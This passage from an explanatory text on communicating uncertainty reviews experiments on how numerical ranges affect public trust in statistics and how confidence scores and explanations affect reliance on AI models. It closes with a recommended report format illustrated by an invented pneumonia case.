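In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

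Across the four online experiments, expressing the uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and expressing it in a sentence lowered trust by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range but fell by 0.21 with a sentence. Readers on the BBC site who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure less certain than other readers did, but trusted it about as much.

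*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment on COVID-19 figures with 10,519 people. Giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly or not at all, and it had no effect on trust in the source. In older studies covered by the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, ranges made officials seem dishonest or incompetent to between 8% and 20% of people, though more people had the opposite reaction.

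Fear of losing trust is a poor reason to leave out a range, since some loss of trust is appropriate when a number really is uncertain. The comparison between numerical ranges and words is less fair than it looks, because "somewhat higher or lower" contains less information than two numbers, and people may reasonably trust a vague statement less.

Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make people see the number as less certain. Halving or doubling the range didn't significantly change how uncertain they thought the number was, either. They noticed the range but not how wide it was, so a report should also say whether the range is wide enough to affect the decision.

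### Confidence scores compared with explanations

These experiments measured trust in official statistics, not whether people make better decisions with a machine's help. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Half the participants also saw how often the model was right about similar people, for example nine times out of ten.

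As intended, people who saw the confidence scores chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them relied on it about equally whatever its confidence. But seeing the scores didn't make people's decisions more accurate. The model was right 75% of the time and people alone 65%, and cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so knowing when to doubt the model didn't help them find a better answer.

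Zhang and colleagues also showed nine other participants a chart of Shapley values for each prediction. The chart made no difference to when they relied on the model, but nine people are too few to rule out a useful effect.

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger study, which recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each version of each task. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose the questions so that the model and people were about equally accurate, which left room for each to correct the other.

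On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words, reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence scores in any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

In the beer and logic tasks, explanations led people to agree with the model more often whether or not it was right, which made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But in the book review task, explanations helped people catch the model's mistakes, perhaps because most of them were obvious.

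The study doesn't show how much the confidence scores helped, because every group that saw the model's answer also saw its confidence. Together with Zhang's results, it suggests that a calibrated score helps people decide when to rely on a model, and that adding an explanation often makes them rely on it more without making them better at spotting its errors.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had seen the AI's answer were right 49.8% of the time, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing an explanation as well didn't make them more accurate (48.8%), though their confidence rose over the course of the experiment. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 27, so this is weak evidence on its own.

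### When a language model says how sure it is

A language model can state its confidence in words, but these statements need checking against outcomes, like any other output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common tests encourage overconfidence. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer scores −3 instead, and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p). This is higher than the 0 for "I don't know" only if p is above 75%.

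*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that users add their own errors by overestimating how often the models' answers are right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between people's confidence and the models' accuracy narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal probabilities. Those models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the remedy should still apply wherever developers can measure a model's confidence separately from what it writes.

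### Accurate probabilities for the wrong question

A precise probability can make people put too much trust in the answer to a badly chosen question. Even if the pneumonia model's probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, and a conformal method had produced a list of outcomes with a valid guarantee, they would still have misled a doctor deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home.

Calibration checks cannot detect a proxy objective, such as medical costs used in place of medical need. This is a serious objection to presenting a probability alone, but a weaker one to using probabilities at all, because without one people still have to act on the output and may take it for certain. The better remedy is to state, in the same sentence as the number, what is being estimated and what actions the estimate assumes will be taken. Doubts that nobody can honestly quantify, such as whether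 the model fits an unusual patient, belong in words beside the number, because a slightly wider range would hide them.

### What to put in the report

A useful report to a decision-maker can be short. It should contain:

- the exact question the system answered, and how it differs from the decision at hand
- the estimate, with a range in numbers and the rate at which such ranges have been right
- the system's record on similar cases, including how many there were and how recent they are
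- any sign that this case differs from those the system learned from or was tested on
- the inputs or assumptions that would change the decision if they were wrong
- known faults, and who will check the outcome

Telling decision-makers how uncertain a result is doesn't require anyone to understand the model's inner workings, but it doesn't replace the reasons that the affected person may be legally entitled to.

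For a patient with pneumonia, an invented report might read as follows:

> This patient's estimated risk of death is 4% with the usual hospital care. Of 500 recent patients here with estimates between 3% and 5%, 21 died. The estimate would rise to 9% if her outstanding blood test is abnormal. She has asthma. Earlier patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, so her risk without intensive care is probably higher, but we have no data to estimate how much higher. This estimate is not suitable for deciding whether to send her home.
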